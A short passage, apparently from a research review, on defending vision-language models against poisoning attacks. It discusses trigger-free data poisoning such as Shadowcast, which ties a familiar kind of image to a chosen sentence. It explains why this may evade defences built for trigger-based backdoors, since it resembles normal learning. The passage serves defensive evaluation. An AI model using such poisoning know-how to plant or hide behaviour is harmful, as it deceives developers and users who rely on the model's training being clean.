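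Jian and Yang also tried image preprocessing and feature-based filtering against their trigger-free attack on preference tuning. The training and repair methods also need testing against trigger-free attacks, because their success against triggers may not carry over. A model trained on a trigger learns to react to something that ordinary training would ignore, which can leave unusual traces in its weights. Under Shadowcast, the model learns to connect a familiar kind of image with an ordinary sentence, so the change may look more like normal learning. A first test would be easy to run, since Xu and colleagues have published their code and their training runs are short.
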